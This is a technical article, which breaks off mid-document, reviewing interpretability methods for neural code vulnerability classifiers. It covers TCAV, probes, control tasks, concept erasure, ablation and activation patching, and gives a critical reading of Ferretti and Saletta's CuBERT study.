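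Entanglement can make TCAV appear to pass a test. In a melanoma study, Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a blue-whitish veil on skin lesions. Its two groups of training images differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the label for the veil, but by 1.22 in the label for blood vessels. TCAV still ranked the veil first often enough to pass. Rahman and colleagues call this result circular because the concept examples for TCAV came from the same labels and contained the same mixture.

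One safeguard is to measure the angles between the CAVs of different concepts. If two concepts should be unrelated but their CAVs point in nearly the same direction, their scores can't be interpreted separately. Another is to match the comparison examples to the concept examples on other properties, such as length and project.

The comparison set can also cause entanglement. Nicolson and colleagues computed CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels in skin lesions, using images with neither type as the comparison set for both. Although the concepts are opposites, their CAVs were more similar to each other than to those of other concepts. This similarity disappeared with random comparison images, but the linear classifiers for the medical concepts were then only 50 to 65% accurate. The TCAV scores were similar with both comparison sets, and many were consistent across layers. Nicolson and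 colleagues concluded that neither set gave meaningful scores for these concepts. Even when scores agree across layers, it is therefore still necessary to check what the CAV represents. In code, a CAV may also encode the label "vulnerable" itself, which a later section covers.

### From images to token sequences

The difference between slope and finite change is mathematical and applies to any network, as does the all-or-nothing score. Wenkmann and Garreau found variation between random samples in the BERT classifier and in SmolLM2, a small language model, though they used film reviews rather than code.

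We infer that layers also disagree and concepts also become entangled in code classifiers. The proof about layers is not specific to images, but the experiments with Elements and ResNet-50 are. Entanglement could well be worse in code, because grammar and programmers' habits make many of its properties occur together. For example, a `catch` block in Java can't occur without a `try`, so a CAV for `catch` will also partly represent `try`. The exception is when the comparison examples include methods with a `try` but no `catch`, such as a `try` followed only by a `finally` block.

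CAVs can also depend on position. For the Elements class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs from examples with stripes on the left scored high, while CAVs from examples with stripes on the right often scored no differently from random CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues saw a similar but smaller difference in a vision transformer, which they call preliminary evidence.

The position of a cast within a method may matter in the same way, though this is again an inference. Averaging over tokens instead of flattening may not fully remove the dependence, because a transformer's activations also carry information about each token's position. To check, one could compute one CAV from methods with a cast near the start and another from methods with a cast near the end, then compare their directions and scores. If they differ, the concept examples should cover both positions evenly. Nicolson and colleagues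 did something similar for images with dark borders: they flipped the images at random, and the linear classifiers became more accurate.

### Many tests and a control with shuffled labels

Testing several layers and concepts increases the risk of chance findings. Ten concepts at six layers make 60 tests, and if none of the concepts has an effect, about three will pass a threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0008. Kim and colleagues divided by only 2, which would be far too lenient for 60 tests.

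The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Rahman and colleagues used, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. The procedure sorts the 60 *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/60, the second with 2 × 0.05/60, and so on. The last *p*-value within its limit passes, along with all those before it. For both corrections, the number of tests must include those on layers and concepts that someone tried but left out of the report.

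A control network can expose errors that these corrections miss. Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, so it could not learn a real link between the concepts and the disease. They had decided in advance that its largest effect should be less than 0.25 times the median for the real melanoma classifiers. With TCAV, it was 0.83 times the median. Two other methods were far below the limit at first, but rose to 0.47 and 0.45 after Rahman and colleagues adjusted for the control's very small logits. One such network isn't enough to rank the methods, but it shows that TCAV can produce large effects even when a classifier has learned no real link between the concepts and the disease.

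TCAV also gave unstable rankings. For classifiers with the same design but different random starting points, the rank correlation between their concept scores averaged only 0.32, while the method that changed the images with an image generator reached 0.88. Anyone who can retrain a vulnerability classifier could run both checks by retraining it from a few new starting points and, separately, on shuffled labels.

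### Scores from an interested party

A company might publish TCAV scores to show that its vulnerability classifier ignores irrelevant properties. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that someone can change such scores without changing the network. They subtly altered the concept pictures so that the network's activations for them resembled those for other pictures. This made stripes appear unimportant for "zebra" and corgis appear important for "honeycomb". The strength of the effect varied with the concept, class and layer. Pictures of stripes altered using one network also hid the concept's importance in two others, one of them a vision transformer.

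Repeating the test with new random examples does not protect against altered concept pictures. Brown and Kvinge used 70 different random sets, and the manipulation still worked because every run included the same altered pictures.

The comparison examples are another weak point. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on these examples, even though the choice of examples is fairly arbitrary. They manipulated a CAV to push the TCAV scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1. They describe this as a worst case, and they worked with activations, not input pictures.

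Source code can't be changed in steps as small as those in a picture, but a seller could probably manipulate a TCAV score in other ways, such as picking convenient methods as examples, renaming variables, or adding comments. Bian and colleagues changed CodeBERT's prediction just by inserting comments.

A TCAV score from a seller is weak evidence until an independent tester has reproduced it with their own examples, because reusing the seller's examples would reproduce any manipulation. The tester needs access to the network's activations and gradients, and should choose the layers, the number of runs and the threshold before seeing any scores. Rahman and colleagues wrote each decision rule into their code before running the test it applied to, and they reported the rule that their method failed.

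## What did the test on a vulnerability classifier find?

*Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?*, published in November 2022, directly tests whether named concepts influence a vulnerability classifier. In this early study, Ferretti and Saletta used CuBERT, a 2020 version of BERT for source code, which is an older and much smaller kind of model than today's large language models. They adapted TCAV to code and measured each concept's influence in two ways. They calculated a share from the model's activations, and they compared the classifier's classifications of programs they had generated for the test.

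The study builds on a conference paper from earlier the same year, *Towards the evolutionary assessment of neural transformers trained on source code*, in which Saletta and Ferretti (2022) looked for concepts in single neurons and generated programs that raised or lowered those neurons' activation. The later article uses whole layers and adds the numerical results discussed below.

### Two classifiers and their training data

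CuBERT had already learned general patterns from a large collection of Java code. Ferretti and Saletta trained it further to produce two separate classifiers. One detects divide by zero (CWE-369). The other detects memory allocation with an excessive size value (CWE-789), such as when a program creates an array using a length from user input without checking it.

The examples came from the Juliet Java suite. The vulnerable class consisted of flawed methods that contain the whole flaw and fit into CuBERT's limit of 512 tokens. The safe class apparently consisted of methods without a flaw from every CWE category except these two. The paper calls these safe methods "potential positive instances", but "positive" must be a slip for "negative", since the flawed methods are the positive ones. The same wording appears in Saletta's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence for Program Comprehension*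 (2022), which repeats the study.

If this reading is right, the CWE-369 classifier's training data contained no repaired divide-by-zero methods, so every method built on a divide-by-zero template was vulnerable and every safe method came from another template. A network could then label all the training data correctly by recognising the template, without learning what a zero check does. Running the classifier on Juliet's repaired CWE-369 methods would be an easy way to check whether it relies on the template.

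A cast could be part of such a template. In one group of CWE-369 cases, NIST lists a divisor that is a random decimal number between 0 and 1. A template that stores the result of a decimal division in an `int` needs a cast, so every method made from it has one, with or without a zero check.

### Four concepts and a random control

Ferretti and Saletta chose four concepts:

- Cast to integer: the method contains at least one such cast.
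- Square brackets: the method contains 12 or more, which usually means that it accesses arrays often.
- Cyclomatic complexity: the value is above 10.
- Many-to-many: the method takes at least one array as an argument and returns an array.

They thought a human expert would look at the first two when searching for these weaknesses, and considered the other two recognisable but not directly related to the weaknesses. As a control, they also created a random concept by labelling the methods arbitrarily.

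CuBERT has 24 layers, each with 1,024 activations for each of 512 token positions. For each layer, the researchers flattened these activations into one list of 524,288 numbers and trained a linear support vector classifier on it. This is a linear probe whose boundary leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups. When a reviewer asked why a linear boundary should be adequate, the researchers replied that they wanted to see how far a linear classifier would get and were not aiming for high accuracy.

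It is unclear how many examples each probe was trained on. The paper's description of its procedure gives 100 methods with the concept and 100 without it, but its results section gives 1,000 of each. Both passages refer to the same accuracies, averaged over ten runs. If the variability of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of examples, as Wenkmann and Garreau found for random examples, a CAV trained on 200 methods would vary about ten times as much as one trained on 2,000.

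Probes for cyclomatic complexity were about 91% accurate at every layer, and probes for casts were 80% to 90% accurate depending on the layer. Both classifiers showed similar patterns. With random labels, accuracy stayed around 50%. Probes on flattened layers would have fitted even random labels and scored far above 50% on their own training examples. The reported accuracies must therefore not have been measured on the training examples, and the concepts are decodable from the layers.

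The random control cannot show that a probe responds to the intended concept. If most methods with a cast share a template, a probe that responds to the template instead will also be accurate. Accuracy on the random labels will still be 50%, because those labels are unrelated to the template.

### A share without a derivative

For the first measure, Ferretti and Saletta chose the layer where a concept's probe was most accurate. They took 100 methods that were labeled vulnerable and that the classifier also flagged, and calculated

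*S* = |{*x* in *X* : *d*(*x*) > 0}| / |*X*|

*X* is the set of 100 methods, and *d*(*x*) is the probe's output for method *x*. The output is positive when *x* is on the concept side of the boundary.

The formula closely resembles the one for the TCAV score but contains no derivative of the logit. It only counts the methods on the concept side, so it computes the concept-side share.

| Concept | Share for CWE-369 | Share for CWE-789 |
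|---|---|---|
| Cast to integer | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Square brackets | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Many-to-many | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Ferretti and Saletta introduce the measure as similar to TCAV, "which uses directional derivatives", but later explain, correctly, that it gives the percentage of vulnerable programs that represent a concept. The numbers do not support their conclusion that a cast has a "much stronger positive effect" on the decision than the many-to-many relation. A share of 0.95 means that the probe placed 95 of the 100 methods on the cast side. If the probe makes few mistakes, nearly all of those methods contain a cast, which a parser could have shown without a neural network.

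The shares are hard to interpret even as a measure of association, because they cover only vulnerable methods. Ferretti and Saletta treat the random concept's share of about 0.5 as a sign of no influence, but that value arises because a probe trained on arbitrary labels puts roughly half of the methods on each side. For a real concept, the relevant comparison is the share among safe methods. If 5% of safe methods fell on the many-to-many side, the 0.15 for CWE-369, which looks like a negative result next to 0.5, would mean that the relation is three times as common among vulnerable methods.

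Ferretti and Saletta could have computed a true TCAV score. They already had the hidden layer's activations and needed only to compute the gradient of the logit at that layer for each of the 100 methods. They point out that gradients with respect to the input are less useful for code than for images, because one can't convert an altered list of numbers back into code. One of the reviewers doubted that discrete data posed such a limitation, but it would not affect TCAV in any case, because TCAV takes its derivative at a hidden layer.

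### One share, three different effects

We can use the two-activation network from the first section to prove that the concept-side share and the concept sensitivity are independent. Its activation *a* is 1 for a cast, its activation *b* is 1 for a missing zero check, and its logit is 4*b* − 2.

This time, the examples for the probe include all four combinations of *a* and *b* equally often, so the probe can isolate the cast. Its output is *a* − 0.5, and the CAV is (1, 0).

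Suppose the classifier flags 100 methods as vulnerable. All have *b* = 1, and 90 contain a cast. The probe's output is 0.5 for those 90 and −0.5 for the other 10, so the concept-side share is 0.9. The gradient of the logit is (0, 4), and its dot product with (1, 0) is 0, so every method has a concept sensitivity of 0 and the TCAV score is also 0. Adding a cast to one of the other 10 methods moves it from (0, 1) to (1, 1) but leaves its logit at 2.

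Changing the last step of the network shows how little the share depends on the output:

| Logit | Concept-side share | Concept sensitivity | Effect of adding a cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4*b* − 2 | 0.9 | 0 | none |
| 4*b* − 2 + *a* | 0.9 | 1 | raises the logit by 1 |
| 4*b* − 2 − *a* | 0.9 | −1 | lowers the logit by 1 |

The three networks all flag the same 100 methods, because the logit is always positive when *b* is 1 and negative when it is 0. Their activations and the probe are also identical, so the share is 0.9 for all three, whether a cast raises the logit, lowers it or has no effect.

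The same argument applies to CuBERT. The calculation uses the model's output only to determine which 100 methods belong to *X*. Replacing all the layers after the probe with any others that flag the same methods would not change the shares in the study.

### Breeding programs for a concept

Ferretti and Saletta expected more from their second measure, which tests the classifiers on new programs. They used dynamic structured grammatical evolution, an evolutionary algorithm that represents a program as lists of numbers. The numbers select grammar rules, which define what can replace each placeholder.

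For example, suppose the placeholder `<expr>` can become `x` (rule 0), `a[x]` (rule 1) or `(int) y` (rule 2). With the numbers 2 and 1, the statement `return <expr> + <expr>;` becomes `return (int) y + a[x];`. Changing the 2 to a 0 removes the cast and gives `return x + a[x];`. Any such change produces a program that follows the grammar.

Each experiment followed these steps:

1. Generate 200 programs.
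2. Run each program through the classifier and record the probe's output *d* at the chosen layer. This value is the program's fitness.
3. Create the next generation. The 4 best programs survive unchanged, and the others come from combining the number lists of two parents (with a probability of 0.9) and from random changes to the numbers (0.1).
4. Continue for 12 generations, then collect all the programs and discard duplicates.

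One kind of experiment used a simplified Java grammar and searched for programs with high fitness, to test whether a strong concept causes false alarms in safe code. The other kind used a grammar with extra rules that force lines containing the weakness into every program. It searched for programs with low fitness, to test whether a weak concept makes the classifier miss a real flaw. Combining four concepts, two classifiers and two kinds of program gave 16 experiments, each with about 2,200 different programs.

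Ferretti and Saletta then split the programs of each experiment into the half with the higher fitness and the half with the lower fitness. They measured the classifier's accuracy on each half. In the following table, the first number in each cell is for the half with the stronger concept signal:

| Concept | CWE-369, vulnerable | CWE-369, safe | CWE-789, vulnerable | CWE-789, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
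| Cast to integer | 0.2 / ~0 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.8 |
| Square brackets | 0.2 / ~0 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.9 / 0.8 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.9 / 0.8 |
| Many-to-many | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.7 |

### Which programs the classifiers flagged

The classifier's accuracy is the share of programs it flags when they are vulnerable, and 1 minus that share when they are safe. The CWE-369 classifier flagged almost none of the vulnerable programs with a weak signal for square brackets, but 20% of those with a strong signal. Among safe programs, the share rose from 40% to 60%. Casts and the many-to-many relation show the same tendency. Ferretti and Saletta conclude that these three concepts make this classifier more likely to classify a program as vulnerable.

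Cyclomatic complexity is the exception. The CWE-369 classifier flagged about 30% of the programs whether the signal was strong or weak, and whether they were safe or vulnerable. Yet probes decoded this concept with 91% accuracy at every layer, and its concept-side share was 0.82. The information was in the activations but seems not to have affected the verdicts. The test could have missed a small effect, because the accuracies have only one decimal place and a change in the logit doesn't show unless it changes the verdict.

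In the CWE-369 results for casts, square brackets and the many-to-many relation, the classifier flagged safe programs more often than vulnerable ones, a pattern that Ferretti and Saletta do not discuss. For casts, it flagged 70% of the safe programs with a strong signal and 40% of those with a weak one, compared with 20% and about 0% of the vulnerable programs. A likely reason is that the search raised the signal in the safe programs and lowered it in the vulnerable ones, and the classifier flagged programs more often when the signal was stronger. There is little sign that the flawed lines affected its decisions. In the complexity experiments, where the signal made no difference, it flagged programs with those lines no more often than programs without them. This fits a network that has learned Juliet's templates and doesn't recognise the flaw in other code.

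The CWE-789 classifier flagged every vulnerable program. Ferretti and Saletta take this as a sign that the concepts affect it less, but the test cannot detect an effect when both halves are at 100%. A concept could lower the logit from 8 to 3 without changing any classification. The experiment on casts has another problem. None of its programs had a negative fitness, so even the half with the weaker signal was on the cast side of the boundary. Perhaps the probe responded to the lines that the grammar forced into every program.

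Only the safe programs are informative for CWE-789. Accuracy on them was lowest, at 0.5, when the many-to-many signal was strong, compared with 0.7 when it was weak. Ferretti and Saletta call this an anomaly that deserves further investigation. For the other three concepts, the classifier was more accurate when the signal was stronger, so it raised fewer false alarms.

The two measures often disagree. The next table sets each concept-side share beside the change in the share of flagged programs from the weak half to the strong half:

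| Concept | CWE-369 share | CWE-369 change, safe | CWE-369 change, vulnerable | CWE-789 share | CWE-789 change, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cast to integer | 0.95 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Square brackets | 0.84 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.74 | −0.1 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.1 |
| Many-to-many | 0.15 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.26 | +0.2 |

For CWE-369, the cast and the many-to-many relation have the same changes, although their shares are 0.95 and 0.15. For CWE-789, the cast has the highest possible share, but programs with a strong cast signal set off fewer alarms. The many-to-many relation has the lowest share and is the only concept with more alarms. Rounding could make a difference close to zero appear as 0.1, but the differences for the cast and the many-to-many relation are too large for rounding to explain their opposite signs.

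### What else differs between the halves

The second measure uses the classifier's output, so it is better evidence of influence than the first. But it compares different programs, and the halves can differ in much more than the concept.

Length is one possible difference. Programs with many brackets tend to be longer, because `a[0]` has four tokens and `x` has one. The probe may even measure length directly. Padding fills the remaining positions when a program has fewer than 512 tokens, and each position has a fixed place in a flattened layer, so a probe for brackets can do fairly well by checking which places contain padding. The result for complexity is some evidence against length as the explanation for CWE-369, because programs with many branches should also be long, and the classifier flagged them no more often.

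Inheritance can also create differences between the two halves. Programs in later generations descend from a few successful ancestors and keep many of their features. If an early program with a strong cast signal also contains a `while` loop, the loop can spread to most of its descendants, although it contributes nothing to the signal. The half with the stronger signal will then contain more loops as well as more casts. Because the programs are related, 1,100 programs in each half also provide much less evidence than 1,100 independent ones would. The total of about 2,200 programs is consistent with a single run per experiment (12 generations of 200 programs, minus duplicates). Repeating each experiment with new starting programs would show which differences persist.

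A more basic problem is that the search selects programs by the probe's output, which is only a proxy for the concept. The probe was trained on Juliet methods, and it could be far less accurate on the evolved programs, which are meaningless and may not even compile. A search through thousands of programs for the highest output will also tend to find programs for which the output is too high. Some programs with a strong cast signal may therefore contain few casts or none. A parser could easily check this by finding the casts in every evolved program, and the two groups could then be formed by whether a program actually contains a cast.

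Ferretti and Saletta also assume that every program from the ordinary grammar is safe, because it has no meaningful behaviour, and that every program with the extra lines is vulnerable. The accuracies depend on these labels, and so does the claim that the experiments produced "ample sets of adversarial instances", meaning programs that deceive the classifier. The labels matter less for the comparison between halves, because the change in the share of flagged programs is the same whatever the correct labels are.

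The CWE-369 results are thus moderate evidence that the classifier's verdicts vary with something that the probes for casts, brackets and the many-to-many relation detect. To attribute this variation to casts, one would have to remove the casts from individual programs and change nothing else.

### The reviewers' request and later work

The journal published the reviews of *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?* with the article. One reviewer asked for more baselines and for ablation studies, which remove parts of a method one at a time to show how much each contributes. In response, Ferretti and Saletta added the random concept. They declined to do the ablations, mostly because their measures concern whole layers, and CuBERT's design doesn't allow whole layers to be cleanly disabled. They also noted that the evolved programs already provide a comparison between strong and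 weak versions of each concept.

The random concept was a useful addition, but it tests the probes and not the classifier's reliance on a concept. The answer about ablations is less convincing. The reviewer had asked which parts of the method matter, but the answer concerns removing parts of the network. Even in the network, one concept can be tested without disabling a whole layer, by removing the concept's direction from the layer's activations and letting the later layers compute the output as usual. A simple ablation of the method would have been to drop the fitness function and generate programs at random from the same grammar. This would show how the classifiers respond to programs that were not found by a search guided by the probe's signal.

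Both researchers studied other questions the following year. *Exploring Neural Dynamics in Source Code Processing Domain* (Saletta and Ferretti, 2023) ranked individual neurons and found that a neuron's entropy is related to how rare its concept is. *Naturalness in Source Code Summarization. How Significant is it?* (Ferretti and Saletta, 2023) reported that networks for describing code in words perform worse without comments and identifiers. This evidence is more direct because it comes from changing the input, but it concerns summarization, not vulnerability classification.

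A different part of Saletta's thesis comes closer to measuring a code-level effect. It examines three CuBERT classifiers that check Python functions for ordinary bugs (a wrong variable, swapped operands, or a wrong operator). For each classifier, Saletta evolved ten functions with an output close to 0.5, the threshold between the two classes. She then made ten altered copies of each function, changing only one kind of element, such as the variable names, and keeping the structure the same. *A Grammar-based Evolutionary Approach for Assessing Deep Neural Source Code Classifiers* (Saletta and Ferretti, 2022) presents related work.

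Changing variable names shifted the output by 0.445 on average for the wrong-variable classifier, but by 0.146 for the wrong-operator classifier. In a second experiment, which searched for the most effective changes over several steps, the wrong-operator classifier was much more sensitive to comparison operators such as `<` (0.202) than to arithmetic operators such as `+` (0.062). Saletta did not expect this and suggests it may point to a bias from training.

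These comparisons avoid most of the problems with the evolved halves, because each altered function has its own original as a control. The effect sizes probably don't apply to typical functions, since a probability changes most easily near 0.5. The experiments also tested types of syntax instead of concepts such as a cast to integer, and Saletta did not use this method on the two vulnerability classifiers.

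## Does the network use a concept that can be read from its activations?

Ferretti and Saletta used probes to read cyclomatic complexity from every layer of their CWE-369 classifier, but complexity did not seem to affect the classifier's decisions. A better way to test whether a network uses a concept is to change the network's activations and measure the effect on its output.

### Why a probe can succeed on unused information

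A probe has its own weights, so it can use information in the activations that the rest of the network ignores. Suppose a classifier computes its logit from 768 activations *a* as *u* · *a* + *c*, where *u* is a fixed list of weights and *c* is a constant. Changing *a* in any of the 767 independent directions at right angles to *u* leaves the logit unchanged. If methods with a cast differ from other methods only along these directions, a probe can detect every cast even though the casts don't affect the logit.

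During its general training on code, a model like CuBERT has to represent grammar, types and names. Later training to detect one weakness puts little pressure on the model to discard this information, because it rewards correct classifications but does not penalise keeping information they don't depend on.

A probe can also learn part of the classification itself instead of reading it from the activations. For example, a probe trained to decide whether each token is a variable can memorise that `parts` and `total` are variables, and then it only has to recognise those tokens. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input.

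### What control tasks rule out

A control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read the part of speech of English words from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept that label the same in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels, which it could predict only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

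| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe does nearly as well on random labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

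Ferretti and Saletta's random concept resembles a control task but is less demanding. They labelled whole methods arbitrarily, so what a probe memorises about one method doesn't help it label another, and any probe will score about 50% on new methods. In Hewitt and Liang's task, a probe can reuse memorised labels in new sentences. A comparable control for casts would give each Juliet template a random label and test the probe on new methods from the same templates. If the probe did as well on this control as on casts, its accuracy on casts could come from recognising templates.

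Selectivity is only a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that accuracy on the control task depends on the probe alone. The accuracy dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one, so it also depends on the activations.

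Control tasks have a more basic limit as tests of reliance, because they never use the network's output. High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe merely memorised its answers, but it does not show that any later layer uses the concept.

### Security signals that the verdicts miss

Several studies have probed language models' activations for information about vulnerabilities. The most detailed, *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, October 2026), studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. Its main dataset pairs 1,618 vulnerable C functions with their patched versions.

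They measured linear probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random example of one class a higher score than a random example of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The median AUROC was 0.877 for telling two types of weakness apart among vulnerable functions, but the AUROC was at most 0.648 for telling vulnerable functions from patched ones. Vulnerable functions were 20% longer on average, but removing the effect of length hardly changed the result (0.64 to 0.66 across the eight models).

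Melo and colleagues also computed a direction from the average patched function to the average vulnerable one. At most layers, the vulnerable function was further along this direction than its patched version in 87–88% of the pairs they had not used to compute the direction. The share fell to 70% at the last layer they examined. Averages for groups of models were slightly lower, at 83% to 86%.

The two results are compatible because scores differ far more between functions than between a function and its patched version. Suppose three vulnerable functions score 2.1, 5.4 and 8.0, and their patched versions score 2.0, 5.2 and 7.9. Each vulnerable function scores higher than its own patched version. But no threshold separates the two groups, and the AUROC is only 0.67, because a vulnerable function outscores a patched one in six of the nine possible comparisons. Comparing scores could therefore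 help someone reviewing a proposed change, who has both versions, but not someone scanning a single function.

The study tests only whether the concept can be decoded from the activations. Melo and colleagues write that the models reliably rank code by risk, but they ranked the functions using a direction computed from the correct labels. They did not alter any activations, so we don't know whether the models use this direction when they give a verdict. They also note that the direction may capture code changes in general, because every pair consists of code before and after an edit. Checking this would require pairs from edits unrelated to security, which are scarce for C.

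*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers. The test set had 147 real Python vulnerabilities, each fixed by changing one function. The probes had not seen any of these vulnerability types in training. For five models, the probes gave the vulnerable function a higher score than the fixed version in 61–67% of cases. The models' written verdicts were the same for both versions in 72–97% of cases.

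Part of this gap arises because a one-word answer discards the model's probability, so two functions with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 both get a "yes". Wiryadi also ranked the two functions in each pair by the model's probability of "yes". When the models had first reasoned step by step, this ranking was correct for 45–58% of pairs, and the probe was significantly better for only one of the five models.

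In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) likewise found that prompted models were right about half the time, no better than guessing, while probes did clearly better. These gaps may mean that the models do not use information that is in their activations. But the probes also had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples of exactly this distinction, while a prompt contains a few examples at most. Only an intervention on the activations can show whether the information affects the answer.

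### Erasing a concept

The most direct intervention on a named concept removes it from the activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this in four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept and take its direction *v*, scaled to length 1.
2. Replace each input's activations *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, which has no component along *v*.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always choosing the most common label.
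4. Run the later layers on the changed activations and compare the output with the original.

For example, suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and a method's activations are (2, 1). The component along *v* is 2, so step 2 subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). Two methods whose activations differed only along *v* now have the same activations.

Step 3 is necessary because other directions may still reveal the concept after the first one is removed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Elazar and colleagues had to remove 22 to 738 directions, depending on the concept, from BERT's 768-dimensional last layer. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The accuracy is high because BERT could see the word in this experiment. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

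| Concept | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, original | Concept erased | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

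A probe can predict from BERT's activations whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always choosing the most common label. But erasing this concept did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Erasing the part of speech reduced it by 32 percentage points, while erasing random directions reduced it by 4. Across the six concepts in the study, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only about 0.09.

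The row for grammatical relations shows why the random control matters. Erasing this concept almost destroyed BERT's predictions, but so did removing 738 random directions. Most of the damage came from the number of directions removed, although Elazar and colleagues still count the concept as important.

A drop in accuracy beyond the random control shows that the later layers depend on something in the erased directions, but it may not be the concept itself. In the two-activation network from the first section, every available example with a cast also lacks the zero check, and the probe's direction is the diagonal. Erasing the diagonal moves an unchecked method with a cast from (1, 1) to (0, 0). This lowers its logit from 2 to −2 and flips the verdict, even though the network's logit does not depend on casts.

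As a second control for this problem, Elazar and colleagues give the network the correct label of the erased concept as an extra input and retrain the later layers. If the accuracy recovers, losing the concept is enough to explain the drop. But if casts and missing checks always occur together, the label "cast" also reveals the missing check, so the accuracy would recover even if the network had used the missing check instead of the cast.

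Even if erasing a concept leaves the output unchanged, the network may have used the concept in earlier layers, or a nonlinear later layer might still recover it from information that linear probes cannot find. The result can also depend on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. When the word was visible, erasing the same information did not lower accuracy.

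### Removing or replacing part of a network

Ablation removes a component of the network instead of a concept. The component can be a whole layer, a single neuron, or an attention head, which is a part of a transformer layer that collects information for each token from other tokens. The simplest way to remove a component is to set its output to zero.

Zero may be an unusual value for a neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 for every method, and the later layers add its output to the logit and subtract a constant 5. The neuron carries no information about any method, but zeroing it lowers every logit by 5 and could flip many verdicts.

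Mean ablation avoids this error by replacing the output with its average over a dataset. In the example, the average is 5 and nothing changes. But the average can also be a value the neuron never outputs. If a neuron outputs 10 for half of all methods and 0 for the rest, its average is again 5.

If the output changes under either form of ablation, the later computation depends on that component for those inputs, but the change does not show which of the component's information mattered. If the output stays the same, another component may have performed the same function.

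Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with values from a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a version with three runs. In the first, the model completes the source sentence, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris". In the second, it completes the target sentence, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". The third run repeats the target sentence but replaces the activations at one layer and position with those from the first run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", those activations were sufficient to cause the change in that sentence.

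For casts, the source could be `share` with the extra `(int)` and the target `share` without it. The cast adds three tokens, so every later token has a different position in the two versions. One can still patch the start-of-text marker, which has the same position in both. Replacing all activations in a layer would give the source's output, because the later layers would receive the same activations as they do for the source. Patching is informative when it replaces only part of a layer, because it shows which part affects the output.

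Each patched value comes from real code, but it may never occur naturally alongside the rest of the target's activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often produce activations outside the network's normal range. It warns that these activations can trigger computations that the network does not otherwise perform.

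Patching along a direction can make a concept appear to affect the classifier's decision when it doesn't. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for methods with a cast and 0 for all others, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for all real code, and the logit is 4 times this activation, minus 2. Casts therefore have no effect. Patching along the diagonal from a method with a cast, at (1, 0), into one without, at (0, 0), moves the target to (0.5, 0.5). Its logit rises from −2 to 0, so the probability of "vulnerable" rises from 0.12 to 0.5. This increase comes entirely from the second activation, which casts never change.

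According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that dormant pathways can make a patch succeed, while Wu and colleagues dispute how common this is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends seeking several agreeing results. Patching should restore a behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and both effects should hold on new examples.

### Steering along a direction

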